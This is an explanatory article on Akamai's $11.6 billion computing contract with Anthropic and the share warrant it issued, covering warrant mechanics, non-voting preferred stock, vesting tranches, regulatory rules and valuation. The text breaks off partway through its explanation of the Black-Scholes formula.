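# Akamai's share warrant for Anthropic: how a cloud supplier gave its customer an option on its own stock

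## The computing contract and the warrant attached to it

On 24 September 2026 Akamai Technologies, a US network and cloud company, announced that the AI developer Anthropic had committed to buy about $11.6 billion of computing capacity from it over seven years. Akamai also issued Anthropic a warrant, which is a right to buy shares in the issuing company at a fixed price until a fixed date. If Anthropic meets every condition, it can buy the equivalent of 7,741,020 Akamai common shares, about 5% of the company, at $111.33 each. The number of shares it can buy grows as it orders more computing, and it stands to gain if Akamai's share price rises above $111.33.

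### The two companies

Akamai, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built its business on content delivery. It keeps servers in thousands of places around the world, stores copies of its customers' web pages and videos on them, and serves each visitor from a nearby machine, so that pages load quickly and the customers' servers do less work. Because Akamai's machines sit between a website and its visitors, they can also filter out attacks, which Akamai sells as a security service. Its newest line is cloud computing, in which it rents out processors and storage. It expanded that line in 2022 by buying the hosting company Linode.

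Security now brings in the most money. Akamai (2026) reported 2025 revenue of $4.208 billion, including $2.243 billion from security and only $314 million from "cloud infrastructure services", its name for the rental business. Most of the remaining roughly $1.65 billion came from delivery, which is shrinking. Novaknown's *Anthropic Can Build 5% Akamai Stake Through Cloud Spending* (2026) reports that revenue from delivery and some smaller cloud applications fell 6% from a year earlier to $395.9 million in the second quarter of 2026. Akamai attributed the fall partly to lower prices on renewed contracts. Riley's *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal* (2026) reports that cloud infrastructure revenue grew 39% in the same quarter, to $99 million. That growth added about $28 million to the quarter, slightly more than the roughly $25 million lost in delivery. For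 the third quarter, IT-Times's *Akamai im 3. Quartal* (2026) again describes strong demand for cloud services alongside single-digit growth in total revenue.

Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models and sells access to them. Training and running these models consists mostly of multiplying large arrays of numbers. AI companies do this on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors that carry out thousands of these operations at once. The contract with Akamai centres on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips found in laptops and ordinary servers, which perform far fewer operations at once but can run any program.

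Akamai's announcement, quoted in *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership* (Kelly, 2026), attributes the purchase to "accelerating CPU workload demands", a phrase that doesn't specify what Anthropic will run on the CPUs. The likeliest use is AI agents, systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps. When a chatbot answers a question, nearly all the work happens on the accelerator. An agent repairing a faulty program also has to open files, compile code, run tests and try again, perhaps for hours, and those steps run on CPUs. Many thousands of agents may run at once, each in its own isolated environment, so demand for CPUs rises with the use of agents. In KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic*, a Reuters report from the day of the announcement, the Emarketer analyst Jacob Bourne also linked the deal to agents and expected infrastructure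 spending to keep growing to support "increasingly compute-intensive agentic workloads".

The contract matters much more to Akamai than to Anthropic. Its $11.6 billion value is more than two and a half times Akamai's 2025 revenue, while Anthropic has other large computing deals. Anthropic has agreed to spend $45 billion on AI computing at a data-center campus that Nscale runs in West Virginia, according to KSL. In July it also signed a 20-year lease at a Kentucky site belonging to TeraWulf, which expects about $19 billion in revenue from the lease, according to Riley.

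### From the May contract to the September announcement

The two companies had been doing business for some months before the warrant. On 5 May 2026 they signed a master services agreement, which sets the general terms between them. Each order under it is a project plan with its own seven-year term.

Two days later, Akamai (2026) disclosed in its first-quarter results that a leading US "frontier model provider", meaning a developer of the most capable AI models, had committed $1.8 billion over seven years. It did not name the customer. Akamai's shares rose more than 26% on the news in late trading on 7 May. On 8 May, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026) identified the customer as Anthropic, citing people familiar with the matter. Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web judged that the contract had turned a promising but small division into Akamai's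 main source of growth, at least if promised revenue is counted, and expected the first of that revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026.

On 18 September the companies signed two project plans, which make up the $11.6 billion, and Akamai issued the warrant. They announced the agreement on 24 September, so some reports give that as the signing date. Akamai's shares rose 22% in extended trading that evening.

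Anthropic has contracted to spend $11.6 billion, but Akamai has not yet received this money and cannot count it as revenue until it delivers the service. According to Akamai's investor presentation, as summarised in *Akamai's 11.6 billion dollar Anthropic deal* (Nordqvist, 2026), the first service will start in late 2027, and revenue will build up through 2028 and eventually reach about $1.7 billion a year. That rate is close to $11.6 billion divided by seven, and it is more than five times what the whole cloud infrastructure business earned in 2025. Akamai left its 2026 revenue forecast unchanged. Before the money arrives, it has to buy and install the equipment, at an estimated cost of $5.5 billion, and Anthropic can end a project plan in certain circumstances, such as a serious outage.

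Press reports cite several other totals alongside the $11.6 billion that Anthropic committed in September. Akamai had announced more than $2.8 billion of multi-year cloud contracts across all its customers earlier in the year, and the September commitment is in addition to these. Anthropic's commitments from May and September add up to $13.4 billion. The "about $20 billion" in many headlines includes the $11.6 billion and another $9 billion that Anthropic could spend in purchases of $3 billion each. Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic* notes that these further purchases depend on both companies agreeing to terms. Anthropic has not committed to them, though they make up nearly half of the headline figure.

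### What a warrant is

Suppose that a company gives someone a warrant to buy one of its shares for $100 at any time in the next seven years.

- If the share stands at $130, the holder can pay $100 for something worth $130, a gain of $30.
- If the share stands at $80, the holder does nothing, since anyone can buy the same share on the market for $20 less.

The $100 is the exercise price, and exercising a warrant means using it. The $30 in the first line is the warrant's intrinsic value, which is what the holder would gain by using it today. In the second line the intrinsic value is zero, but the warrant is still worth something because the share may rise back above $100 before the seven years are up. The warrant's fair value is an estimate that includes this chance. Anthropic's position in early November 2026 was much like the second line, as Akamai's shares had fallen to about $78 and the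 exercise price was $111.33.

A company can attach conditions to a warrant. A portion of the warrant vests, or becomes usable, when the holder meets the condition for it. Anthropic's warrant vests in four portions, called tranches, and each depends on what Anthropic pays or orders.

If Anthropic exercises the warrant, Akamai will issue new shares and existing shareholders will own a smaller fraction of the company, which is called dilution. Akamai had 144 million common shares outstanding on 30 June (Akamai, 2026). The 7.74 million shares behind the warrant equal 5.4% of that number, or 5.1% of the total after they are issued, so "about 5%" is fair on either basis. These percentages are "as-converted", meaning that the preferred shares Anthropic would receive are counted as if they had already become common shares.

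Unlike a gift of shares, a warrant can yield nothing even when the shares still have value. If a $100 share falls to $80, someone who was given the share can still sell it for $80. The warrant in the example yields nothing at that price, and it may expire without ever yielding anything.

Anthropic has not invested cash in Akamai. An investor who buys new shares pays for them upfront, but a warrant holder pays the exercise price only if it exercises the warrant. Exercising the full warrant would require Anthropic to pay about $862 million in cash, which it would have no reason to do at a share price of $78.

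The warrant is most like the stock options that many companies give their staff, which pay off in the same way. Employees usually earn their options by staying in the job for a number of years, while Anthropic earns its warrant by making a first payment and then placing larger orders.

A warrant does not oblige its holder to buy shares, so it is little evidence of what the holder believes. Bourne, the Emarketer analyst, said the potential stake could be taken as "a vote of confidence" in lasting demand for AI computing. The $11.6 billion commitment is better evidence of Anthropic's confidence, because Anthropic has to pay it if Akamai delivers. The warrant is, if anything, a sign of Akamai's confidence, because Akamai accepted possible dilution in exchange for orders it expects to be profitable.

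### The terms in outline

The main terms come from Akamai's filing with the US securities regulator, which Novaknown reports in detail.

| Term | Anthropic's warrant |
|---|---|
| Date of issue | 18 September 2026 |
| Life | Seven years |
| What Anthropic may buy | Up to 387,051 Series B preferred shares, which carry no votes |
| Equivalent in common shares | 7,741,020 (20 for each preferred share), about 5% of Akamai |
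| Exercise price | $111.33 per underlying common share |
| First tranche | 40% of the warrant, on Anthropic's first payment under Project Plan 3 |
| Other three tranches | 20% of the warrant each, for every further $3 billion that Anthropic commits |

The first tranche of the warrant, worth about 2% of Akamai, becomes usable only after a payment is made. The other three, worth about 1% each, become usable only if Anthropic places orders that it may never place.

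Akamai has described the agreement as its first cloud deal with a customer to include a warrant, so the $1.8 billion contract in May did not have one. Other suppliers of AI computing had given customers equity before, though. Tom Leighton, Akamai's co-founder and chief executive, told Bloomberg that issuing the warrant was "a serious step" but made sense in this case. "It helps bring the companies together," he said.

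Leighton's explanation is general, and Akamai's announcement quoted nobody from Anthropic. The vesting schedule suggests a more commercial motive. Three fifths of the warrant vests only if Anthropic makes purchases beyond the $11.6 billion, which gives Anthropic a reason to place its next large order for CPUs with Akamai rather than another supplier. That incentive is weaker the further Akamai's share price is below $111.33, because an additional tranche is then worth less to Anthropic.

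## The shares Anthropic could buy: non-voting preferred stock

If Anthropic exercises the warrant, it will receive Series B preferred shares, a separate class from the Akamai common shares that trade on Nasdaq. Each preferred share has the same claim on Akamai's money as 20 common shares but carries almost no voting rights. The warrant covers 387,051 preferred shares, which correspond to the 7,741,020 common shares in Akamai's announcement.

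The $111.33 exercise price is for one underlying common share, so a whole Series B share costs 20 times as much, or $2,226.60. KSL incorrectly gives $111.33 as the price of each Series B share, which would make the full holding cost Anthropic $43 million instead of about $862 million.

### What a Series B share gives its holder

Preferred shares often pay a fixed dividend, and if the company closes down, their holders usually get a fixed sum back before common shareholders get anything. According to Novaknown, the holder of the Series B shares instead receives dividends and liquidation proceeds as though the shares had already become common stock. If Akamai pays a dividend of $1 on each common share, a Series B share receives $20. If Akamai closes down and sells its assets, it pays its creditors first, and each Series B share then receives 20 times as much as a common share. Creditors' claims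 include $7.6 billion of convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, according to Akamai's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter.

The dividend right may not matter much. Akamai's cash flow statement for the first half of 2026 shows $616 million in share buybacks and no dividends. A buyback helps a Series B holder as much as a common shareholder, because each remaining share then represents a larger part of the company. Warrant holders ordinarily receive no dividends, so Anthropic would have to exercise the warrant before it could receive any.

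Each common share has one vote, but a Series B share has none unless the law of Delaware, where Akamai is incorporated, requires one. Delaware's corporation statute gives holders of a class or series a vote on any charter amendment that would worsen its rights. As the only holder of Series B shares, Anthropic could therefore block an amendment that halved their dividend. It would have no vote on Akamai's directors, executive pay or an ordinary merger.

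Anthropic can't gain voting rights by converting the shares it holds. Novaknown reports that the Series B shares don't convert while Anthropic or one of its wholly owned subsidiaries holds them, but convert automatically when transferred to anyone else. On that wording, shares transferred to a subsidiary 90% owned by Anthropic would also become voting shares, and Anthropic would control them indirectly. Lawyers usually prevent this by limiting transfers to affiliates.

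### Why Akamai used preferred stock, and why 20 to 1

Akamai's charter authorises 700 million common shares, and the company had issued only 153.4 million by 30 June, but all common shares carry votes. To create non-voting common stock, Akamai would have had to amend its charter, which requires a stockholder vote. Preferred stock was easier to use. Akamai's *Description of Securities Registered Under Section 12 of the Exchange Act* (2026) explains that the board can create a new series of preferred stock and set its voting, dividend and conversion rights without asking stockholders. The board does this by filing a certificate of designations with the state, and the certificate becomes part of the charter.

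The charter also authorises only 5 million preferred shares. Akamai had already assigned 700,000 of these to a Series A, though it had issued none of them, which left 4.3 million. If each Series B share had equalled one common share, the warrant would have needed 7,741,020 Series B shares, more than were available.

Judging from the numbers, the limit therefore probably explains why the ratio isn't one to one, but it can't explain why Akamai chose 20. At two to one, the warrant would have needed 3,870,510 preferred shares, which is within the limit but 90% of the remaining supply. At 20 to one it uses 9%, leaving enough for ten more warrants of the same size. Saving preferred shares for later deals would be a sensible reason for a high ratio, but a ratio of 10 or 50 would have done that too.

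Novaknown describes the preferred shares as "initially convertible" into 7,741,020 common shares, which suggests that the ratio of 20 common shares per preferred share can change. Warrants and convertible shares normally include clauses that protect the holder when a company reorganises its stock. If Akamai split each common share into two, each worth half as much, a Series B share would lose half its value without an adjustment. With the usual adjustment, it would convert into 40 of the new shares, and the exercise price would fall to about $55.67 per common share. Some warrants also adjust for special dividends or for new shares sold cheaply, and those terms would be worth more to Anthropic.

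### How large the stake would be

Press reports put the stake at "about 5%" or "up to 5%". The exact figure depends on which Akamai shares are in the denominator.

| Akamai shares counted | Number | Warrant shares as a percentage of this number | Percentage after adding the warrant shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding on 30 June 2026 | 143,591,450 | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Outstanding on 3 August 2026 | 143,716,609 | 5.4% | 5.1% |
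| Diluted average, second quarter of 2026 | 153.7 million | 5.0% | 4.8% |

The new shares would equal 5.4% of Akamai's existing shares, and Anthropic would own 5.1% of the company after the exercise. Every other shareholder's stake would shrink by the same 5.1%, so a 1% stake would become about 0.95%.

The last row uses the larger share count that Akamai reports for diluted earnings per share. It includes some shares the company may have to issue to staff and to holders of its convertible notes. The shares Anthropic could buy come closest to a round 5% when measured against this count, so Akamai may have sized the warrant on a similar basis, but that is a guess.

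KSL's figure of "up to 5%" is slightly too low if it is a percentage of the common stock outstanding, because both methods then give more than 5%.

Anthropic's potential percentage will also change over the warrant's seven years, because the warrant covers a fixed number of shares unless an adjustment clause applies, while the number of other Akamai shares varies. Buybacks raise the percentage and new issues lower it. In the first half of 2026, Akamai bought back 5.0 million shares and issued or reissued 3.9 million, mostly to employees, so the total fell by 1.1 million.

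### One share, from exercise to sale

Suppose that part of the warrant has vested and Akamai's common stock trades at $140, up from about $78 in early November 2026. Anthropic exercises the warrant for one Series B share and pays Akamai $2,226.60. Because that share represents 20 common shares, it is worth about $2,800, and Anthropic has a paper gain of about $573.

Anthropic then keeps the share for a year. If Akamai pays a dividend of $1 per common share, Anthropic receives $20. The Series B share gives Anthropic no vote at Akamai's annual meeting, where 20 common shares would have given it 20 votes.

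Finally, Anthropic sells the Series B share to a pension fund. The transfer turns it into 20 common shares, which the fund can vote or sell on the exchange. Investors often pay less for non-voting shares, but the fund receives voting ones, so it should be willing to pay close to the full market price. Anthropic gives up the vote only while it holds the share.

When Anthropic exercises the warrant, the other shareholders' claim on Akamai's dividends and assets shrinks. Their voting power shrinks only when Anthropic sells the shares, which carry no votes until then. If Anthropic exercised the whole warrant and never sold, the other shareholders would own about 95% of Akamai and still cast practically all the votes.

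Anthropic might not be able to sell the shares immediately. A warrant issued to a single customer is normally a private placement, and US securities law restricts the resale of shares acquired that way. For a company that files regular reports, as Akamai does, the usual wait is six months, which starts at exercise if the holder pays the exercise price in cash. A holder can avoid the wait by negotiating registration rights, which oblige the company to register the shares with the securities regulator so that the holder can sell them to the public. A warrant agreement may also restrict whom the holder can sell to, for example by excluding the issuer's competitors, or bar the holder from transferring the warrant itself. Novaknown doesn't report whether Anthropic's agreement contains any of these terms. They could substantially affect how much money Anthropic ends up with, because Akamai's share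 price could fall a long way in six months.

### Merger, disclosure and listing rules

Buying a large block of shares in a US company can create legal duties for the buyer or the company. Some of these duties depend on whether the shares carry voting rights, so making the Series B shares non-voting changes which duties apply.

The lack of voting rights most clearly affects merger notification. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties to a large purchase of voting securities must notify the US antitrust agencies and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. In 2026 the threshold is generally about $134 million. The first tranche alone would cost Anthropic about $345 million, so buying that many common shares would be well above the threshold.

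The Act defines voting securities as those that let their holder vote for directors, either now or after conversion. The Series B shares may seem to meet this definition because they can become common stock, but the rules under the Act exempt the purchase of convertible securities that have no present vote and require notice only before conversion. A Series B share converts only once Anthropic no longer holds it, so Anthropic should be able to exercise the whole warrant without filing. Someone who bought a large block from Anthropic would acquire voting stock and might have to file.

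The exemption for non-voting stock may help Anthropic less than it seems to. The Act also exempts holdings of up to 10% of a company's voting securities if the buyer acquires them solely as an investment and takes no part in the company's basic business decisions. Anthropic might have qualified for that exemption even with common stock, though as a large customer it would have had to be careful about relying on it. A purchase that is exempt from filing can still be challenged, because the Clayton Act's ban on share purchases that may substantially lessen competition also applies to non-voting stock.

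A different rule requires anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5% of a registered class of voting shares to file a public report with the securities regulator. The rule excludes non-voting classes. It counts voting shares that an investor has the right to acquire within 60 days, but Anthropic has no right to convert its Series B shares into common stock for itself. Anthropic should therefore have nothing to report under this rule, however much of the warrant it exercises.

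If the warrant had covered common stock, Anthropic would still have stayed below 5% until it committed to the full additional $9 billion of orders. The calculation includes only the vested part of a warrant and adds the investor's own exercisable shares to the denominator, the same method used for the 5.1% figure. On the June share count, Anthropic would have held 2.1% after its first payment under Project Plan 3, 3.1% after an additional $3 billion of orders, and 4.1% after an additional $6 billion. The full $9 billion would have taken it just above 5%, but with 3.5 million more Akamai shares outstanding, it would have ended at 5% or slightly less.

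Nasdaq's 20% rule wouldn't have required Akamai to get shareholder approval even if the warrant had been for the same number of voting shares. The rule requires approval when a company privately issues stock equal to 20% or more of its existing common shares or voting power at a price below a minimum based on the market price. The shares under Anthropic's warrant equal 5.4% of the number outstanding before the issue. Delaware's restrictions on business combinations with large shareholders wouldn't have applied either, since Akamai gives their general threshold as 15% of the voting stock.

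The only regulatory benefits of non-voting stock are therefore avoiding one possible merger filing and a disclosure duty that might never have applied to Anthropic. These benefits may have influenced the design, but they are weak evidence of what the companies intended. Akamai also had a commercial reason to withhold the vote, because a customer that helps elect its supplier's directors could have some influence over the people who approve its next contract.

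## What Anthropic must do before it can use the warrant

Anthropic can exercise each of the warrant's four tranches from the moment it vests until the warrant expires in September 2033.

| Tranche | What Anthropic must do | Share of the warrant | Equivalent in common shares | Percentage of Akamai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Make its first payment under Project Plan 3 | 40% | 3,096,408 | About 2% |
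| Second | Commit $3 billion beyond the initial $11.6 billion | 20% | 1,548,204 | About 1% |
| Third | Commit another $3 billion ($6 billion extra in all) | 20% | 1,548,204 | About 1% |
| Fourth | Commit another $3 billion ($9 billion extra in all) | 20% | 1,548,204 | About 1% |

### The first payment

None of the warrant vested when Anthropic signed the contract, as Novaknown points out. The first tranche depends on a payment under Project Plan 3, which is probably one of the two plans the companies signed in September, judging by its number. Payments under the $1.8 billion contract from May should not count, then. The Next Web reported that the May contract would bring Akamai $20 million to $25 million in the fourth quarter of 2026, so Anthropic may pay Akamai for a year before it can use any of the warrant.

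The payment that triggers the first tranche could be small, since Novaknown mentions no minimum. Akamai expects the September order to eventually bring in $1.7 billion a year. At that rate, a month of service would cost about $140 million, or 1.2% of the commitment. The first bills should be lower because the service will still be building up. Anthropic could therefore earn 40% of the warrant by paying about 1% of its commitment or less, an amount that would mainly confirm that the project has started.

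Akamai expects to begin service under the September order in late 2027. If Anthropic pays as it receives the service, the first tranche will vest around then or in early 2028, with a little under six years left to exercise it. An advance payment would bring the date forward and help Akamai cover its costs before service begins. Lincoln (2026), in *What Akamai Technologies (AKAM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that Akamai planned to spend about $1.7 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 on memory and other components for the Anthropic contract. Akamai said it would pay for its expansion mainly from existing cash and operating cash flow, which would include any advance from Anthropic. Lincoln doesn't report that any of the warrant had vested by early November, and it probably hadn't, since service was still a year away.

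If Akamai falls behind, Anthropic may have to wait longer for its first tranche. Delays at suppliers and outside data centers had already pushed about $30 million of revenue on two of Akamai's cloud deals from the fourth quarter into 2027, according to Lincoln. By then, Akamai had contracted for all the data-center space and power for the September order and secured about 70% of the hardware and other components. Unless the agreement extends the warrant's expiry date, each month of delay would give Anthropic one less month to use the tranche.

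### More shares per dollar for later orders

The initial $11.6 billion contract comes with 40% of the warrant, which works out to about 267,000 common shares per billion dollars. Each further $3 billion brings another 20%, or about 516,000 shares per billion. Anthropic therefore earns nearly twice as many shares per dollar on the expansion as on the original order.

This fits the idea that the warrant is mainly meant to win future business. Anthropic signed the first order on the day it received the warrant, whereas Akamai will have to compete for later ones. One could also argue for the opposite schedule. By the time Anthropic places another large order, its software will already be running on Akamai's machines and will take work to move, so Akamai might expect to need a smaller inducement. Akamai may also have simply preferred round numbers, with 2% of the company for the first order and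 1% for each expansion.

The later tranches vest in steps. If Anthropic commits an extra $2.9 billion, no more shares vest, but the next $100 million vests 1.55 million shares at once. Anthropic therefore has a reason to enlarge or bring forward an order that would fall just short of a threshold.

It is unclear whether smaller orders add up toward vesting a tranche. Novaknown describes the trigger as each additional $3 billion of "contractual value", which suggests a running total, while Telecompaper describes it as each additional $3 billion purchase, which could mean a single order. Akamai plans to keep enough capacity for new deals of several hundred million dollars, according to Lincoln. Ten orders of $300 million each would vest a tranche if orders accumulate, but would vest nothing if each order has to reach $3 billion.

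Anthropic can't vest these tranches on its own, because the two companies have to agree on the terms of each expansion. Akamai can refuse an order that looks unprofitable, which would also avoid the dilution. This makes the $9 billion, which Lincoln calls an "option", weaker than a true option, which would let Anthropic buy on terms already fixed even if Akamai no longer liked them. Akamai would also have to weigh the capital expenditure. The initial contract needs about $5.5 billion, and at the same ratio another $3 billion order would need about $1.4 billion. Ed McGowan, Akamai's chief financial officer, said that its 2028 revenue outlook assumes no orders from the $9 billion.

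### Why the timing of a commitment matters

The second, third and fourth tranches vest when Anthropic signs an agreement for more service, before it has paid for any of that service and possibly before Akamai has installed the equipment.

Take a $3 billion order that Anthropic signs in January 2029, with service starting a year later and payments spread evenly over seven years. The date on which the tranche vests depends heavily on the test:

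- **Commitment:** the tranche vests in January 2029, when Anthropic signs.
- **Capacity delivered:** it vests in January 2030 at the earliest, and later if Akamai is late.
- **Money spent:** Anthropic doesn't finish paying the $3 billion until the end of 2036, more than three years after the warrant expires, so the tranche never vests.

A test based on the full amount spent would therefore have been almost useless to Anthropic, though Akamai could have vested a small portion with each payment. Anthropic also seems likely to still owe money on the initial order when it has to exercise the warrant or let it lapse. Late 2027 to September 2033 is just under six years, and if Akamai's projection is right, six years at $1.7 billion a year comes to about $10 billion, less than the $11.6 billion commitment.

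Vesting on commitment favours Anthropic, which gets its reward before it spends the money. Akamai's other shareholders bear the risk that the spending doesn't follow. In return, Akamai gets a signed order when it most needs one, before it buys the hardware.

### How firm the commitments are

Anthropic's obligation to pay depends on Akamai delivering the capacity and keeping it available. Anthropic will pay the full $11.6 billion if both companies do what they agreed to for the whole term, and could pay less if they don't.

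According to Novaknown, Anthropic can end a project plan after a material outage only under specified conditions. The commitment would be weak if an outage of one afternoon were enough, but a right that required repeated failures over several months would do little more than protect Anthropic against a supplier that had stopped working.

Other events can end the master services agreement itself. One is a material breach that the company at fault fails to fix. Typically, the injured company gives notice of the breach and can terminate if it isn't fixed within a set period, often 30 days. Such clauses usually protect both sides, so Akamai could probably terminate if Anthropic stopped paying. The agreement can also end if a direct competitor of Anthropic gains control of Akamai. Ending the master agreement would normally cancel every order under it, not just the one order covered by a project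 plan.

Under the reported terms, none of these rights would release Anthropic from its order if its agents turned out to need fewer CPUs or if another supplier offered cheaper ones. Some contracts also include a right to terminate "for convenience", meaning for any reason after a notice period. Novaknown reports no such right here, and one without a heavy fee would make the $11.6 billion much less secure.

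The amount Anthropic owes can also rise. According to Lincoln, the contract adjusts the price to protect Akamai's margins if components it hasn't yet ordered become more expensive. An increase might conceivably count as additional contractual value and help vest the second tranche, but it would be unlikely to vest it alone. Even if the 30% of components not yet ordered made up 30% of the whole $5.5 billion budget and doubled in cost, the extra expense would be about $1.65 billion, well short of the $3 billion required.

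Akamai said it would file the full agreement with its report for the quarter to 30 September, which was due by 9 November. The filing may not reveal every condition, because US securities rules let a company redact parts of a contract that are not material to investors and that it treats as confidential. Companies often redact prices and technical standards, so the definition of a material outage could stay private.

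### If Anthropic cancels Project Plan 3 after the first payment

Suppose Anthropic makes its first payment in December 2027 and the first tranche vests. Four months later Akamai has a serious outage, and Anthropic uses its right to end the plan.

If the reported trigger is correct, Anthropic keeps the tranche even if the contract ends, because it made the first payment required for vesting. A vested right normally survives the end of the contract that created it unless the parties agreed otherwise, for example through a clawback clause that lets the issuer take the right back. Novaknown says that vesting is "subject to the agreement's conditions", which could include such a clause.

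A fair clawback would have to depend on the reason for the cancellation. Taking the tranche away after a cancellation caused by Akamai's own outage would penalise Anthropic for Akamai's failure, but Akamai would have a much better case if Anthropic had stopped paying.

Without a clawback, Akamai could lose most of the plan's revenue and still owe Anthropic the right to buy about 2% of the company. But the loss to other shareholders might be small, because Akamai's share price would probably fall on the news, which would make Anthropic less likely to exercise the tranche.

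The trigger could also work against Anthropic. If Project Plan 3 ended before the first payment but the other September plan continued, Anthropic might spend billions of dollars with Akamai without vesting the first tranche. A carefully drafted agreement would let a replacement plan trigger vesting instead.

### If Anthropic commits $3 billion and later terminates

In this case Anthropic signs a $3 billion expansion in 2029, the second tranche vests, and Anthropic then terminates after paying $400 million, less than a seventh of the order. If vesting depends only on the commitment, Anthropic keeps the right to buy all 1.55 million shares.

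It would be hard for Anthropic to get shares by making a promise it doesn't intend to keep. Akamai would first have to agree to the order. Anthropic would then need a valid reason to leave, such as an outage at Akamai, which it can't cause. If Anthropic refused to pay, Akamai could sue for damages that might far exceed the tranche's value. A more realistic danger to Akamai's shareholders is an expansion that both companies enter in good faith and that later fails.

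Anthropic could terminate the $3 billion order and sign a new one of the same size a year later. Whether the new order vests the third tranche would then depend on how the total is calculated. If the total includes everything Anthropic has ever signed, the extra orders add up to $6 billion and the tranche vests. If it includes only commitments still in force, the new order restores the earlier $3 billion of extra orders and vests nothing. The same question would arise if Anthropic cancelled part of the original $11.6 billion before expanding. Akamai would want the second method, because under the first it could give up another 1% of the company without any net gain in business.

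### If another company buys Akamai

A takeover of Akamai would affect the computing contract and the warrant separately. The contract would probably continue if the buyer were a private equity firm or a telecoms company, but the master agreement could end if the buyer were a direct competitor of Anthropic. OpenAI would surely count as a competitor. Whether Google and Microsoft would count might depend on the definition, since both sell cloud computing as well as developing AI models. Anthropic might still prefer to stay, because leaving would mean replacing a very large supply of CPUs.

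The warrant needs rules for a cash takeover, in which the buyer pays a fixed sum for each Akamai share and the old shares disappear. Warrant agreements commonly pay the holder the difference between the offer and the exercise price, or replace the warrant with one over the buyer's shares. At an offer of $130 per common share, a cash payment would give Anthropic $18.67 for each share it had the right to buy. The total would be about $58 million if only the first tranche had vested, or about $145 million if the takeover caused the other three to vest early.

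Novaknown doesn't report which approach Akamai's agreement uses, or whether unvested tranches would vest early, carry over to the new owner or lapse. If they carried over but the master agreement ended, Anthropic couldn't realistically vest them, because it would no longer be placing orders.

The offer price could matter more than any of these clauses. From the early November 2026 price of about $78, a buyer would have to offer a 43% premium to reach $111.33. Buyers of listed companies often pay premiums of 20% to 40%. A cash takeover at such a premium would give Anthropic nothing for the warrant under the first approach and end the chance that Akamai's shares recover before 2033. Under some warrant agreements, the holder receives an estimate of the warrant's fair value as compensation for that lost chance. Such a clause would help Anthropic most if a buyer came while Akamai's shares were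 cheap.

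## What the warrant is worth and how Akamai accounts for it

The warrant's value depends mainly on Akamai's share price, which fell from $128.99 on the evening of 24 September 2026 to $77.84 six weeks later. The Black-Scholes formula, a standard way of valuing options, puts the whole warrant at about $414 million at the 24 September close and about $244 million on 9 November. Akamai's accounts should use the earlier value, because under US rules a supplier normally measures equity given to a customer on the day of the grant. The supplier then deducts that value from its revenue, even if the customer never makes money from the equity.

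### Where the $111.33 comes from

The exercise price is the volume-weighted average price of Akamai's shares over the 30 trading days before 18 September. This average counts each trade in proportion to its size. If 1,000 shares change hands at $100 and 3,000 at $120, the volume-weighted average is $115, while the simple average of the two prices is $110. Averaging over six weeks limits the effect of any one unusual day on the exercise price.

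The 30 days counted back from 18 September begin around 6 August, when Akamai published its second-quarter results. The companies announced their contract only on 24 September, so the news could raise the share price but not the exercise price, and Anthropic stood to gain from any rise its own order caused.

The exercise price gave Anthropic no obvious discount to the market price. Kearing (2026), in *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Shares Gap Down on Analyst Downgrade*, reports that an Akamai executive sold shares at an average of $105.63 on 15 September, three days before Akamai issued the warrant. The shares closed at $110.40 on 24 September, still 93 cents below the exercise price. Companies usually set the exercise price of employee stock options at or near the market price too, so that the holder gains only if the shares rise. A penny warrant, such as the one AMD gave OpenAI with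 an exercise price of one cent, is worth almost as much as the shares from the start.

The timing may have helped Anthropic. The exercise price is 17% below the average of $134.54 that Akamai paid for the shares it bought back in the second quarter. The same averaging formula would probably have produced a higher price in June.

Anthropic must pay the exercise price in cash, about $862 million for the whole warrant. Many warrants also permit a "net exercise", in which the holder pays nothing and receives only enough shares to cover its gain. At a share price of $140, a net exercise of the full warrant would give Anthropic the equivalent of about 1.6 million common shares, worth $222 million. A cash exercise would give it the equivalent of all 7.74 million, worth $1,084 million, leaving the same $222 million gain after it pays the exercise price. The cash requirement matters more to Akamai,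 which would receive $862 million but issue almost five times as many shares.

### What the warrant would have yielded on each date

The first tranche probably won't vest until late 2027, so the intrinsic values below are what Anthropic would have gained if it could have exercised the whole warrant on the date given.

| Date in 2026 | Akamai share price | Intrinsic value per share | Intrinsic value of the whole warrant |
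|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September, close | $110.40 | $0 | $0 |
| 24 September, after hours | $128.99 | $17.66 | $137 million |
| 25 September, an executive's sale | $125.62 | $14.29 | $111 million |
| 5 November, before quarterly results | $77.84 | $0 | $0 |
| 6 November, close | $83.09 | $0 | $0 |
| 9 November, last trade reported | $81.34 | $0 | $0 |

The after-hours price of $128.99 is 17% above the day's close. KSL reported a 22% jump that evening, probably using a price from a different time, since prices can move quickly when few people are trading.

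*Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Announces Earnings Results* (Wallace, 2026) gives the 5 November price, which was $8.09 lower than the day before. The shares recovered to $83.09 by the close on 6 November. On 9 November, according to Kearing, they opened at $78.73 after the broker Robert W. Baird cut its price target from $140 to $92, and then regained part of the loss.

Akamai's shares would have to rise 37% from $81.34 to reach the exercise price. Analysts disagreed about whether that was likely. At Baird's target of $92, the warrant would have no intrinsic value, while at the average target of $137.82 that Kearing gives, it would be worth $205 million. That average may be too high because it may include targets set before the latest news.

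Wallace reports that Akamai's highest share price in the year to 5 November was $165.45. At that price, the warrant would yield $419 million. The shares would have to pass $240 for Anthropic to make $1 billion from it.

### The Black-Scholes formula

Intrinsic value leaves out the nearly seven years in which Akamai's shares could recover. To account for that time, analysts often use a formula that the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. They showed that a trader could reproduce an option's payoff by holding some of the shares, bought partly with borrowed money, and adjusting the holding as the price moved. The option should cost the same as this substitute, and calculating that cost doesn't require predicting whether the shares will go up.

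For a share that pays no dividend, the formula is:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ × √T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ × √T

- C is the value of the right to buy one share.
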